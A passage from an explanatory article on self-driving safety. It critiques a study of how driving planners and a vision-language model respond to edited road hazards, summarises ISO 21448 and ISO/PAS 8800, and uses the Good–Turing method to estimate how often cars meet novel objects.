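| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 |

The planners responded to the edits, mostly by changing the car's planned position along the road, but the changes were usually too small or in the wrong direction. The oldest of the seven planners, from 2022, performed best, and one from 2026 performed worst.

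These rates are alarming, but the study lacks the comparisons needed to interpret them. Luo and colleagues used the paths from the unedited scenes only to measure the shift, and didn't report how many of them would have crossed the hazard region. A planner with an unsafe rate of 78% avoided the hazard in a useful number of scenes if 95% of those paths would have crossed the region, but hardly reacted if only 80% would have. The study also gives no score for a human driver or an ideal planner, so it is unclear how many of the hazards a car could have avoided at its speed. The cars never drove the planned paths, so a planner had no chance to correct itself a moment later.

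The results also don't show that missing training examples caused the failures. If unfamiliar objects were the main problem, the planners should have done much better with a blocked lane, which is often just a stopped vehicle, than with a damaged road surface. Of the four planners with separate scores, AutoVLA's clearance score was 3 points higher for blocked lanes, Impromptu VLA's was less than a point higher, and the other two planners' scores were lower. These results look more like a weak response to hazards of every kind. A better test of the data's role would be to train copies of one planner with and without edited examples of a particular hazard, then test them on real recordings of it.

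Luo and colleagues also asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose one of five responses, such as slowing down or stopping. It chose an acceptable one 51.9% of the time, and in 45.5% of hazardous cases its choice was not cautious enough. When a second model first wrote a short note on the hazard, accuracy rose to 70.7% and the share of insufficiently cautious choices fell to 29.2%. But the second model had the definitions of all 21 kinds of hazard, which work much like a class list. The test doesn't show how well it would describe other kinds of hazard, or how often it would warn of a hazard on an empty road.

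### Deciding which unknowns are acceptable

Two international documents deal with the last step of the argument, that the remaining unknowns are tolerable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working detector that doesn't recognise a carriage. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and give evidence that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low. They must set and justify the acceptable level themselves.

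ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and takes a similar approach to training data. Under it, developers should use the vehicle's safety requirements to decide what a dataset has to contain, analyse how gaps or labelling errors could cause harm, check the finished dataset, and keep it up to date. Neither document includes a class list, so a company following them would still have to decide whether its cars need to recognise donkeys and give reasons for its decision.

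Statisticians use the Good–Turing method to estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind. The probability is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a company has logged 100,000 unusual objects on the road, and 500 kinds appear only once, about 0.5% of the unusual objects its cars meet next will be of a kind it has never recorded.

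At that rate, if a car meets one unusual object in its path every ten hours, it will meet a new kind about once in 2,000 hours. A fleet of 4,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet 20 new kinds every day. The estimate also assumes that tomorrow's roads resemble those in the log, so it is of little use for a city the company has just entered. Whether 20 a day is acceptable depends on what the cars do when they meet such an object, which can't be determined by counting training images.
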